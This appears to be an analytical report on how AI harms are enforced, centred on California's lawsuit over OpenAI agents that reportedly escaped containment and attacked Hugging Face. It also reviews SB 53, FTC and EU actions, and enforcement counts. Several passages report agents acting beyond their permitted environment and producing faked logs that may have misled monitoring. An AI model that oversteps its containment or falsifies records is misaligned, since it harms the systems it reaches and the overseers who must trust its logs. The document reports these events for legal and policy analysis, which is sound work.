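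Bonta also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the inquiry. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued less than seven weeks later. That is a short time for a large document request, so OpenAI may argue that it was still negotiating over what to hand over. In the lawsuit, a judge can settle that dispute and order the company to produce the documents.

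### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

California is seeking an order forcing OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, along with civil penalties and any profits from the practices the state calls risky.

The penalties could be tiny or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. Penalties for misleading statements can be much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a companion law on false advertising, because misleading marketing materials for pelvic mesh implants were counted individually. The deception claim would therefore probably bring larger penalties. Hugging Face was not hurt by believing anything OpenAI said,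 but in a case brought by the state, Bonta only has to show that the public was likely to be misled.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. The company says it will keep working with Bonta's office.

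The first point is partly fair, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI and California has not sued either of them. But having the same technical problem as its competitors does not excuse a company for misleading the public. The independent reports are also only a partial defense, because of what the reviewers agreed to leave out.

### Public nuisance, from lead paint to AI agents

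Public nuisance is an old legal tool against things like blocked roads and foul-smelling trades. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as something that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It becomes public when it affects a whole community, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. A court can order whoever is responsible to abate the nuisance, which means ending it or paying to clean it up.

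Governments have tried for decades to use this law against makers of harmful products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it for indoor use despite knowing it was dangerous. They eventually paid $305 million. In 2008 Rhode Island's highest court threw out a similar verdict because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children.

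The opioid cases split in much the same way. Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that nuisance law does not cover making and selling a lawful product. In 2024 Ohio's highest court ruled that a product liability statute barred the claims behind a $650 million judgment against three pharmacy chains. In California, a state judge ruled for four drugmakers in 2021, and a federal judge ruled against the pharmacy chain Walgreens the next year. Many companies settled to avoid the uncertainty of a ruling.

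California's suit avoids the main objection in those cases because OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone. OpenAI was running them in its own research environment, so it can't argue that the danger had passed out of its possession. The attack is more like a quarry's blasting throwing rocks onto the neighbors' land than like harm from a bottle of pills.

OpenAI has a better argument about the word "public". The agents attacked one company for two and a half days and, on the state's account, reached a limited number of other systems. That may have wronged each victim without interfering with the whole community. Bonta answers that the threat continues. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes him as saying that without safeguards the models "pose a danger to anything connected to the internet". Courts can sometimes stop a nuisance before it does damage,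 but they usually want evidence that harm is likely, not just possible. The details of the 80 incidents would matter here, which may be why the state is so frustrated at not getting them.

The Florida Attorney General had already made a nuisance claim against OpenAI in the June 2026 suit over ChatGPT, asking a court to abate a "dangerous public nuisance" and to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Florida's claim concerns a product that millions of people use, so the objections that defeated Oklahoma's and Ohio's claims fit it much better than the later one.

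### The frontier AI law in the background

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It was written for companies like OpenAI that develop "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

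The lawsuit doesn't depend on SB 53, which is not one of the two laws in the complaint's caption and does not appear in the state's summary of its case. The state could still invoke it indirectly, because a business practice that violates another statute counts as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta would have had trouble relying on the reporting duty. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and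 in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, on catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. When they wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood, which found the faked logs, published their report in late August, after Snow had testified. The case for calling the incident deceptive is therefore stronger now than when the state reached its view, but the catastrophic risk condition would still be an obstacle.

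Another part of SB 53 looks closer to Bonta's allegations. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large developers from misstating whether they follow their published frameworks. The maximum penalty is 400 times that of the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta may have preferred the older law because it also covers ordinary safety claims, so he doesn't have to show that the claims concerned a disaster on the scale SB 53 covers.

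New York and Illinois have laws similar to California's, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three. All three define critical safety incidents identically, so the hack arguably fell outside each of them. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 after OpenAI and others opposed it. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this, but the claim is plausible because SB 1047's reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of controls. Such incidents were reportable only if they demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

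SB 53 partly covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the bill text that the law firm Sidley published. But those summaries depend on what the developer chooses to assess, and wouldn't necessarily reveal an attack that had already happened.

In August OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure eighteen days before OpenAI's proposal. A Business Insider journalist suggested a cynical reading, that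 the proposal lets OpenAI advertise how dangerous its models are and take credit for restraint. Both motives could be real, and the proposal would be an improvement either way.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to ensure in November. The report defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules. That defense is awkward after this summer, when the public learned about the attack because the victim noticed it and OpenAI chose to admit its role.

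### Other states and the FTC

In August, attorneys general from a coalition of 15 states quickly wrote to OpenAI to demand an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then subpoenaed the company and announced an investigation into its "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". This wording presents as fact what the investigation is meant to determine, and it remains an accusation.

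The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it had opened an inquiry, and it sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. It can compel information through a civil investigative demand, which must describe the conduct and the law at issue. It can also use Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing and which it used to study companion chatbots.

If a case followed, it would probably rest on Section 5 of the same act. Deception would be the simpler charge, because the FTC could compare safety claims with internal records, as it did with DoNotPay. Unfairness would be harder to establish because the direct victim was a technology company, not a consumer, though the FTC could point to people whose data was on systems the agents reached.

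The nearest precedents are the FTC's data-security cases, in which the attackers came from outside the company. In this case the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, which it allegedly failed to contain. A court would probably consider this a small extension of those precedents if OpenAI did miss weeks of warnings. A first violation would usually bring no civil penalty, so the realistic federal outcome is an order governing how the company tests its models.

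### The European Commission and the research exemption

By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, Euronews reported. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. A formal investigation would come before any finding of a violation.

The Commission would be acting under the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever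 is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for failing to supply information, whereas California had to raise its complaint about stonewalling in a lawsuit.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and at least one of the models behind the attack was unreleased.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face does not seem to meet that definition, because OpenAI meant the agents to stay inside. The Act therefore appears to produce an odd result, in which a company loses the exclusion if it runs a careful field trial but keeps it if its agents escape.

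The Commission has two better replies. First, the Act's duty to assess systemic risks expressly covers risks that arise from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Second, the exclusion does not cover a model already on the market, so OpenAI could not rely on it for GPT-5.6 Sol if it was selling that model in Europe by July. The Commission may also prefer to examine how both companies test their models now, which would avoid an argument over whether it can punish conduct from before August 2.

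## What the cases have in common and what the published counts add

The table compares the 13 matters covered in most detail so far. The time column shows the time from the triggering event, or from when it became public, to an authority's first public step against the company.

| Matter | Trigger | Enforcer | Legal theory | Time to first public step | Remedy | Did it stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
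| DoNotPay | "Robot lawyer" claims, from 2021 | FTC | Deception | About 3 years, to a complaint | $193,000; evidence for claims | Yes |
| Rytr | Review tool, April 2021 | FTC | Supplying the means to deceive; unfairness | 3 years 5 months, to a complaint | Ban on review tools | No, the FTC cancelled it after a year |
| Rite Aid | Reuters article, July 2020 | FTC | Unfairness | Almost 3 years 5 months, to a lawsuit | Five-year face-recognition ban; deletion | Yes, but the chain closed in 2025 |
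| iTutorGroup | Rejected applicant, early 2020 | EEOC | Disparate treatment by age | About 2 years, to a lawsuit | $365,000; no age screening | Yes |
| Earnest | College default rate, dropped in September 2017 | Massachusetts | Disparate impact; unfairness; inaccurate rejection letters | Almost 8 years, to a settlement | $2.5 million; yearly testing | Yes |
| Hello Digit | Overdraft complaints since 2017 | CFPB | Deception | About 5 years, to a consent order | $2.7 million fine; refunds | Company did not contest it |
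| Bank of America | Fraud filter, September 2020 | CFPB and OCC | Unfair and abusive practices | 1 year 9 months, to consent orders | $225 million in fines; refunds | Bank did not contest it |
| Clearview AI | Privacy groups' complaints, May 2021 | Five European authorities | No legal basis under the GDPR | 9 months, to the first fine | €95.7 million in the EU | EU fines final but unpaid; UK fine under appeal |
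| ChatGPT in Italy | Data breach, March 2023 | Garante | Several GDPR breaches | 10 days, to a block | Four-week block; €15 million fine | Court annulled the fine |
| Character.AI | Teenager's suicide, February 2024 | Kentucky | Deception and unfairness | 1 year 11 months, to a lawsuit | None yet | Pending |
| ChatGPT in the US | Family's lawsuit, August 2025 | Florida, then nine other states | Mainly deception | 10 months, to a lawsuit | None yet | Pending |
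| Grok | Sexual images, January 2026 | Ofcom, California, the European Commission and others | Platform safety, deepfake, privacy and consumer laws | 7 days, to an investigation | None yet | Pending |
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face's disclosure, July 2026 | California and others | Public nuisance; unfair competition | 39 days, to a subpoena | None yet | Pending |

In at least seven of the 13 cases, someone outside government exposed the problem. Reporters exposed it at Rite Aid, a rejected applicant at iTutorGroup, campaigners at Clearview, and families in the two chatbot cases. Anyone with an X account could see what Grok was doing, and Hugging Face found the intruders in its own systems.

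Seven of the 11 matters with an American enforcer involve deception. That count includes Rytr, which allegedly gave others the means to deceive, and the state suits over Grok and the agents. Only iTutorGroup and Earnest depend mainly on unequal treatment.

All seven completed American matters ended in settlements, so "Did it stand?" mostly means that the company chose not to fight and the agency did not later change its mind. The FTC did change its mind over Rytr. The two companies that fought did so in Europe, and both won at first. OpenAI won on jurisdiction, and Clearview won before a British tribunal, though a higher tribunal later sided partly with the regulator. Two cases are too few to say that regulators lose when challenged, and the settlements don't show that they would win.

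In the time column, regulators seem to speed up from years to days, but some of that change comes from what agencies disclose. The FTC normally investigates in private, so its times run until it files a complaint, while Ofcom's run only until it announces that it has opened a case. Comparing only lawsuits narrows the gap slightly. Baltimore sued over Grok in 78 days and California sued over the agents in 123, compared with more than three years for Rite Aid.

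The other distortion, which is harder to correct, is that the table can include something that happened in 2026 only if someone acted on it within the year. If a lender started using a variable like Earnest's today and the state took as long to act as it did with Earnest, the case would appear in 2034.

Acting quickly has also not yet produced remedies. No court or regulator has ordered a change to Grok or to OpenAI's testing, although xAI and OpenAI made changes themselves. Of the penalties that companies actually paid, Bank of America's were the largest, over a fraud filter that few people would call AI.

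### Five ways to count

Thirteen well-documented matters are not a representative sample, but several groups have compiled larger lists for different purposes. The broadest American one is *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) by Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm that defends companies against state attorneys general. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published a rival count, *State Attorneys General & Privacy*, by Bernstein and Frascella (2025).

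Chien and colleagues collected discrimination cases to tell machine-learning researchers what investigators need. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022) is a review covering Europe by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that gets much of its funding from companies. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) instead starts from reported AI incidents and looks at who responded.

| Compiler | Scope | What counts as an entry | Total | AI or algorithm entries |
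|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troutman Pepper Locke | State privacy, security and AI enforcement, 2020 to April 2026 | Lawsuits, settlements, investigations, sweeps, guidance, letters | 307 | 36 |
| Bernstein and Frascella | State attorneys general on privacy, 2020–2024 | Lawsuits and settlements with companies | 222 | 6 |
| Chien and colleagues | US algorithmic discrimination, to May 2025 | Public and private suits, complaints, investigations | 15 | 15, four of them by public bodies |
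| Future of Privacy Forum | Automated decisions under European data protection law, to 2022 | Court rulings, regulators' decisions, opinions, guidance | Over 70 | All |
| *What Comes After Harm?* | Reported AI incidents | Incidents | About 1,060 | 176 led to legal action, 23 of them begun by public bodies |

The published totals differ mainly because trackers count different things. On the day the FTC cancelled its Rytr order, it also sent warning letters about fake reviews to ten companies, according to JD Supra's *The AI Enforcement Seesaw*. A tracker that includes letters would show new enforcement that day, while one that counts only orders would show one fewer order.

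### What the 307 state activities are

The cover of the Troutman report gives the dataset as "307 enforcement actions", but the firm also counts sweeps of whole industries and "stated regulator enforcement priorities", meaning guidance, advisories and policy announcements. Investigations and actions make up 259 of the 307, so the other 48, about one in six, have no particular target.

The firm gives each activity one main category and then as many tags as fit. The 36 AI activities carry these:

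| AI tag | Activities |
|---|---|
| Governance and risk management | 17 |
| Unfair or deceptive practices | 13 |
| Transparency and disclosure | 12 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 11 |
| Synthetic media | 11 |
| Chatbots | 6 |
| Bias and discrimination | 4 |
| Automated decisions | 3 |
| Model safety | 3 |
| Health care | 1 |
| Government and law enforcement use | 1 |
| Cyber misuse | 1 |

The 36 activities have 83 tags in total, more than two each on average, so the tag counts cannot be added up or read as shares of cases. The most common tag, governance, describes what an authority wants companies to do, not a harm that anyone suffered. The tagging also looks incomplete, because the firm puts 16 activities in a group for particular uses and harms, but the four tags in that group (chatbots, bias, health care and government use) add up to only 12.

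### Recounting early 2026

The report's main claim about AI is that enforcement is surging. It counts nine enforcement activities in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 12 in the first four months of 2026, from which it projects about 36 for the year.

An appendix lists all 43 activities of every kind from those four months, so outsiders can check the 12. Eight of the 12 are guidance, statements of priorities or letters. Elsewhere the firm says seven, perhaps because it left out a letter that 42 attorneys general sent to Congress rather than to a company.

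That leaves four entries with a defendant. The appendix gives only a date, a state and the description "AI company" for each, but two are easy to recognise. Kentucky's entry for January 8 matches its lawsuit against Character.AI, and California's for January 14 matches the opening of its investigation into xAI. An investigation is not an enforcement action, so only Kentucky's entry certainly qualifies. Pennsylvania's entry from February and Delaware's from April might also qualify, so between one and three of the twelve "actions" are enforcement actions.

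Entries without a defendant inflate the AI category more than the rest. Only four of the 12 AI entries in the period have a defendant, compared with 23 of the other 31. The firm publishes no such list for earlier years, so outsiders cannot recalculate the 2025 figure to find out whether lawsuits had increased. The published list shows only that at most 28 of the 36 AI entries have a defendant.

The firm was nevertheless right about the direction. Between May and November 2026, states filed at least 14 lawsuits against AI developers:

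- ten over ChatGPT, by Florida, Oregon and the eight states that sued together in October;
- two over Grok, by Virginia and Oregon;
- one over Character.AI, by Pennsylvania;
- one over OpenAI's agents, by California.

That is a real surge, though one aimed at only three developers, and the guidance documents of early 2026 were weak evidence for it.

### A coalition of 57

The firm also reports that the three largest coalitions in its dataset, of 57, 42 and 36 states and territories, were all AI actions from early 2026, and it calls the largest "a thunderclap signal". The appendix assigns those 57 to the Kentucky entry. But Kentucky sued Character.AI alone, as Bloomberg Government reported at the time, and Digital Policy Alert, a separate tracker of technology regulation, records the suit as the work of one attorney general. Bernstein and Frascella count only 56 attorneys general in total,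 including those of the District of Columbia and five territories.

The 57 is probably a data-entry mistake. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Regulatory Intelligence Platform* (2026) explains that the firm used AI to collect and organise its data, though that does not show that the AI caused the mistake. The 42 are the signatories of the letter to Congress. The 36 seem to combine California's investigation of xAI with the joint letter that 35 attorneys general sent nine days later. If so, none of the three coalitions was suing anyone.

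Bernstein and Frascella publish three counts of the same material, and how often attorneys general appear to work together depends on the count used. The first counts every state's participation, including in letters and investigations, and totals 2,328. The second counts each lawsuit or settlement once, for a total of 222. The third merges separate cases against the same company over the same conduct, for a total of 162. Multistate coalitions make up 85% of the entries in the first count and 14% in the second.

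Counting by participation inflates the AI figures just as much. Their category for algorithms and automated systems has 58 entries when each participant is counted, but only six cases. One settlement, with the payment processor ACI, accounts for 50 of the entries because 50 attorneys general joined it. Merging suits over the same conduct likewise reduces the 14 state lawsuits since May to about four.

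### Settlement money

The Troutman report puts settlements for early 2026 at $560,000, from two deals of $515,000 and $45,000. Its text also describes two much larger settlements from the same months. A carmaker agreed to pay California $12.75 million over the sale of drivers' data, and a gaming platform agreed to pay Alabama $12.2 million over child safety. The appendix lists a carmaker in California and a video game provider in Alabama, but without amounts. Including the two larger settlements brings the total to about $25.5 million, some 45 times the published figure, and none of that money came from an AI entry.

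Small choices also change Troutman Pepper Locke's "baseline." The firm's published report leaves out seven actions from before 2020 and has a median settlement of $530,000. Another version includes them and has a median of $632,500. Both exclude the 12 largest settlements. A company using the median to plan for a settlement would budget about a fifth more if the older cases were included.

The firm's data cannot support its finding that 76% of investigations and actions end without payment, or its inference that early engagement helps. The firm records when a matter began but not when it closed, so it counts pending lawsuits as matters without payment. The 76% includes Kentucky's suit, which could cost Character.AI millions.

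### What counts as AI

Each compiler also had to decide which cases belong. Of Bernstein and Frascella's six algorithm cases, two are plainly about AI: Vermont's suit against Clearview and a Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies over accuracy claims for its health-care software. Two concern tenant-screening tools. The other two involved serious failures of ordinary software. A coding error at Equifax lowered people's credit scores, and ACI mistakenly tried to take mortgage payments out of homeowners' bank accounts.

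Many stronger candidates for the algorithms category are in other categories. The paper classifies the suits over RealPage's rent-setting algorithm as antitrust, and says that any of the cases about social media feeds could have gone under algorithms. Those cases include separate suits by 18 states against TikTok in 2024, so one classification decision could have raised the algorithms count from six to dozens.

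AI cases also appear in lists of privacy enforcement, where they are easy to miss. Francis, Hales and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Privacy Enforcement in 2025*, count 15 public actions under the states' comprehensive privacy laws that year. One is Utah's suit against Snap, which partly concerns its chatbot, My AI, and the location and biometric data it allegedly collects. The total falls to ten without five Texas lawsuits against television makers, which contain no claim under the state's privacy law, only a footnote warning that one may follow.

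Even an agency's own list needs checking. In a footnote, the FTC (2025) names ten companies that it says it required to substantiate claims about AI safety, bias or efficacy. Two of them are the alcohol-delivery service Drizly and the merchandise site CafePress, but the FTC's cases against those two were about data breaches. The footnote was probably meant for a different line, about how long companies keep data. The document links 24 companies to AI enforcement if the footnote is counted and 15 if it is not.

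### What a search can find

Chien and colleagues searched a database for documents that used "algorithm" at least three times near words such as "discrimination" or "bias". This search would miss a complaint that mentioned only "software" or a "filter", although their wider web searches might catch it. They kept 15 matters from the 88 database results and the web searches combined.

Only four of those 15 came from public bodies: the cases against Rite Aid, iTutorGroup and Meta, and New York's Apple Card inquiry, which found no violation. The other eleven were private suits or complaints, so counting all 15 as government actions would overstate enforcement almost fourfold.

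The list by Chien and colleagues also misses some government cases. Massachusetts used its civil rights law against two tenant-screening firms, Buildium and Tenant Turner. Both cases are in EPIC's list but missing from theirs, which does include a federal housing complaint that advocacy groups filed against Tenant Turner. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that no realistic set of searches would find everything.

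EPIC's method was slower and probably better. Students and staff read the press releases of all 56 offices, using archived pages where necessary, and EPIC sent each office its list to check. The count still covers only what attorneys general had made public, and it leaves out cases against individuals and most deceptive advertising. Searching judges' opinions instead would miss nearly every American matter in the opening table, because settlements rarely produce an opinion. *Visible to the Court* (2026) uses federal opinions, so it is better read as a study of litigation than of enforcement.

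The lists overlap less than their totals suggest. EPIC has six algorithm cases from 2020 to 2024, or nine matters if two letters and an investigation are included. Troutman has ten AI activities for the same years, nine of them from 2024. EPIC's list includes two matters from 2023, the ACI settlement and a letter to Madison Square Garden about facial recognition, so the two lists must differ in at least one place, and probably in several.

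### The European review

The European review has a higher count but covers a different subject. Its "more than 70 cases" consist of 19 court rulings and over 50 decisions, opinions and guidance documents from regulators in 18 European countries, the UK and the EU's own data protection supervisor. The authors chose them to explain how the law works, so the total is a poor measure of how often anyone enforces it.

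The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies only when software decides alone and the decision significantly affects a person. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022) report in *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* that regulators check whether a human reviewer had the authority, training and competence to overturn the result, because a token reviewer does not exempt a system from the rule.

Where the rule did not apply, regulators could often use the GDPR's general duties instead. Italy's authority faulted the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for not verifying the accuracy of the systems that managed their riders. The FTC made a similar complaint against Rite Aid, but the Italian authority did not need to prove substantial injury.

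The European list also includes public bodies, such as universities that used proctoring software and an Austrian agency that scored jobseekers' prospects. The American lists are almost entirely about companies. EPIC deliberately included only companies, and the one public body accused in Chien and colleagues' list is New York's parole board, which inmates sued.

### Agreement, and who is counting

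In the American lists, enforcement relies mostly on general consumer protection law. That law features in all six of EPIC's cases, and deception is the most common of Troutman's tags for misconduct. Francis and colleagues find the same pattern at the FTC, where the new leadership has concentrated on children and deceptive AI marketing.

Discrimination cases by public authorities are also rare. Troutman tags four of its 36 AI activities as bias, and Chien and colleagues, who searched only for discrimination, found four government matters. That agreement is stronger evidence than any of the totals because the compilers had different interests. A defence firm benefits if clients believe that enforcement is accelerating. EPIC campaigns for more enforcement and has itself filed complaints with the FTC. The FTC published its list as Lina Khan was leaving as chair, and the list covers June 2021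 to January 2025, almost exactly her time in the role.

None of these interests makes a list wrong. EPIC publishes enough of its data for critics to redo its count, but Troutman keeps its detailed data for clients and hides company names in its public appendix, so a mistake like the 57-state coalition can go unnoticed.

The other lists all start from an action by an authority or a plaintiff. *What Comes After Harm?* starts from incidents, and its numbers reflect much less well on regulators. Public bodies led investigations into 220 incidents but began legal action in only 23, about 2% of all the incidents the study covers. The true share is somewhat higher, because the study's example of a regulatory investigation is a fine, which Spain's data protection authority imposed on the company Plastic Forte for using facial recognition without proper consent. The study also includes only incidents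 that somebody reported.

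## Harms that draw few or no cases

The 2% figure from *What Comes After Harm?* is an action rate, the share of harms of a given type that lead to an enforcement action. Most claims about regulators' priorities instead rely on each type's share of all enforcement actions. A type of harm can account for a large share of all actions but have a low action rate, or the reverse.

Suppose regulators bring 10 actions over 1,000 misleading AI advertisements and 5 actions over 10 wrongly frozen bank accounts. A wrongly frozen account is then 50 times more likely to lead to an action than a misleading advertisement (50% versus 1%). But advertising makes up two thirds of the cases, so anyone reading them would think regulators mostly police advertising.

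That conclusion depends on an accurate count of freezes. If another 990 people lost access to their money and nobody recorded it, the true rate for freezes is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, half the rate for advertisements. The rate also depends on the unit counted. The FTC's one action against Rite Aid covered thousands of false matches, so dividing actions by incidents would make the agency look almost inactive.

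### Counting the harms

No public source counts AI harms directly. The closest substitutes are two collections of news reports and two government complaint systems. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project, records alleged harms or near harms involving an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that also lists "hazards", or events that could plausibly lead to harm.

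| Source | Size | How an entry gets in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,600 incidents | Volunteers submit news stories, and editors check them |
| OECD monitor | About 19,660 incidents and hazards by early December 2026 | Language models sort news stories |
| FTC fraud reports | 3 million in 2025 | Consumers, companies and other agencies send them |
| CFPB complaints | 6.6 million in 2025 | Consumers complain about a financial company |

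The two news collections differ twelvefold in size, and better detection explains only part of the gap. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software adds articles to an event for four days. Later stories will probably enter as separate events, so an inquest or a lawsuit may count as a new incident. The same page gives the monitor's daily yield as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would make action rates much easier to calculate.

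The volunteer database has the opposite problem, because it depends on what a few people happen to read. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report that 123 named contributors sent in 84% of the database's submissions. They also describe the stages a harm has to pass before it reaches either collection: someone has to notice it, blame it on AI, record it and tell somebody, and the database has to pick up the report and accept it. Some cases are lost at each stage. A chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral will probably get through, but a credit model that marks down certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't.

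Mengesha and colleagues warn that a rising count can mean more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use. Their test case, US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, shows how uncertain the numbers are. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase must come from a few entries that describe general warnings or company statistics, since the others concern single people or safety tests.

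Complaint systems record only what people choose to report, a small part of what happens to them. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* says law enforcement agencies believe only 2% to 6.7% of fraud victims report their losses. It also cites an FTC estimate that Americans lost $196 billion to fraud in a year, compared with $12.5 billion in reported losses for 2024. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* found about 200 complaints against major AI companies in the agency's database, when ChatGPT alone had about 700 million weekly users, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*.

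The CFPB's complaint counts are too large to take at face value. The *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows complaints rising from about 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025, when 88% were about credit reporting. The CFPB says credit-repair firms and others are misusing the complaint system. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud, but one nationwide credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of those. That company has an interest in calling complaints fraudulent, so the true number of fraudulent complaints is unknown.

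### Where incidents and cases part ways

The mix of reported harms looks quite different from the mix of cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which uses a language model to label every entry in the AI Incident Database, finds that systems for generating images, voices and video now account for around half of reported incidents. Its broad categories are probably sound, but its severity ratings deserve less trust. In the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human experts rated ten incidents and agreed on severity only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

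According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), the same labels show an eightfold rise since 2022 in reports of scams, disinformation and other malicious use. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unidentified AI developer. When a deepfake is anonymous, the regulator has no one to name in the complaint. Grok drew cases within weeks partly because its developer was known.

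*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives an example from Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of high-school girls circulated in 2023. One girl said more than 30 students were affected. Police could not recover the images, which students had shared in private chats. The Justice Department said federal law already covered sexual images of minors made with AI, but at the time it could not point to a prosecution. The incident led to bills in the New Jersey legislature and Congress, but not to a case against whoever made the tool.

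AI scams are even harder to count, because a victim usually can't tell whether the voice on the phone was a clone. Nearly one in three fraud reports in 2025 concerned impostors, according to FTC data. Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026) says the agency brought 40 fraud actions in fiscal 2025. That is roughly one for every 75,000 fraud reports, although the two figures cover slightly different years and one action can reach thousands of victims. Even so, the actions recovered more than $1.8 billion for consumers.

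False advertising, by contrast, dominates the FTC's AI cases but generates few incident reports. An inflated claim about a writing detector doesn't look much like an "incident" and seldom makes the news until the FTC sues. Dividing cases by reported incidents would therefore give a misleadingly high action rate, because the FTC's own lawsuits would have prompted most of the reports.

Richards and colleagues' study of 962 incidents is not quite suited to measuring accountability, though it is sometimes cited for that purpose. The researchers looked closely at 48 incidents that editors had tagged as having a response, meaning a public acknowledgement from the company responsible. They found that 97% of the tagged reports did not fit that definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. The study is still useful for comparing similar incidents, and the most striking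 gap in its results concerns governments.

### Benefit agencies and police

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often without an employee looking at the file. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and found 93% wrong. No federal consumer agency sued. The state's attorney general might have pursued a private company for the same conduct, but was the agency's lawyer and defended it. Claimants brought a class action and settled for $20 million in 2022.

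California offers a clearer comparison because a bank and a state agency both cut people off from the same unemployment benefits. The CFPB and the OCC fined Bank of America over its fraud filter. The state's Employment Development Department also locked out large numbers of claimants, and Stewart records that it reversed course in 2021 after public outcry and pressure from legislators. Political pressure changed the department's conduct, as enforcement did the bank's, but it brought no penalty.

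Indiana sued IBM over an automated welfare system that had wrongly denied many people benefits, and IBM had to pay the state $78 million. But Indiana sued as a dissatisfied customer, so the money compensated the state for its own losses, not the families who had lost their benefits.

European authorities have done better. The Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawfully using the nationality of people who applied for childcare benefits, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The tax administration had wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. One arm of the state was fining another, years after the damage, but the fines put an official finding on the record. The GDPR lets each country decide whether its authority may fine public bodies, and Austria doesn't allow it. In 2020, Austria's authority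 ordered the state employment service to stop scoring jobseekers, but a court overturned the order.

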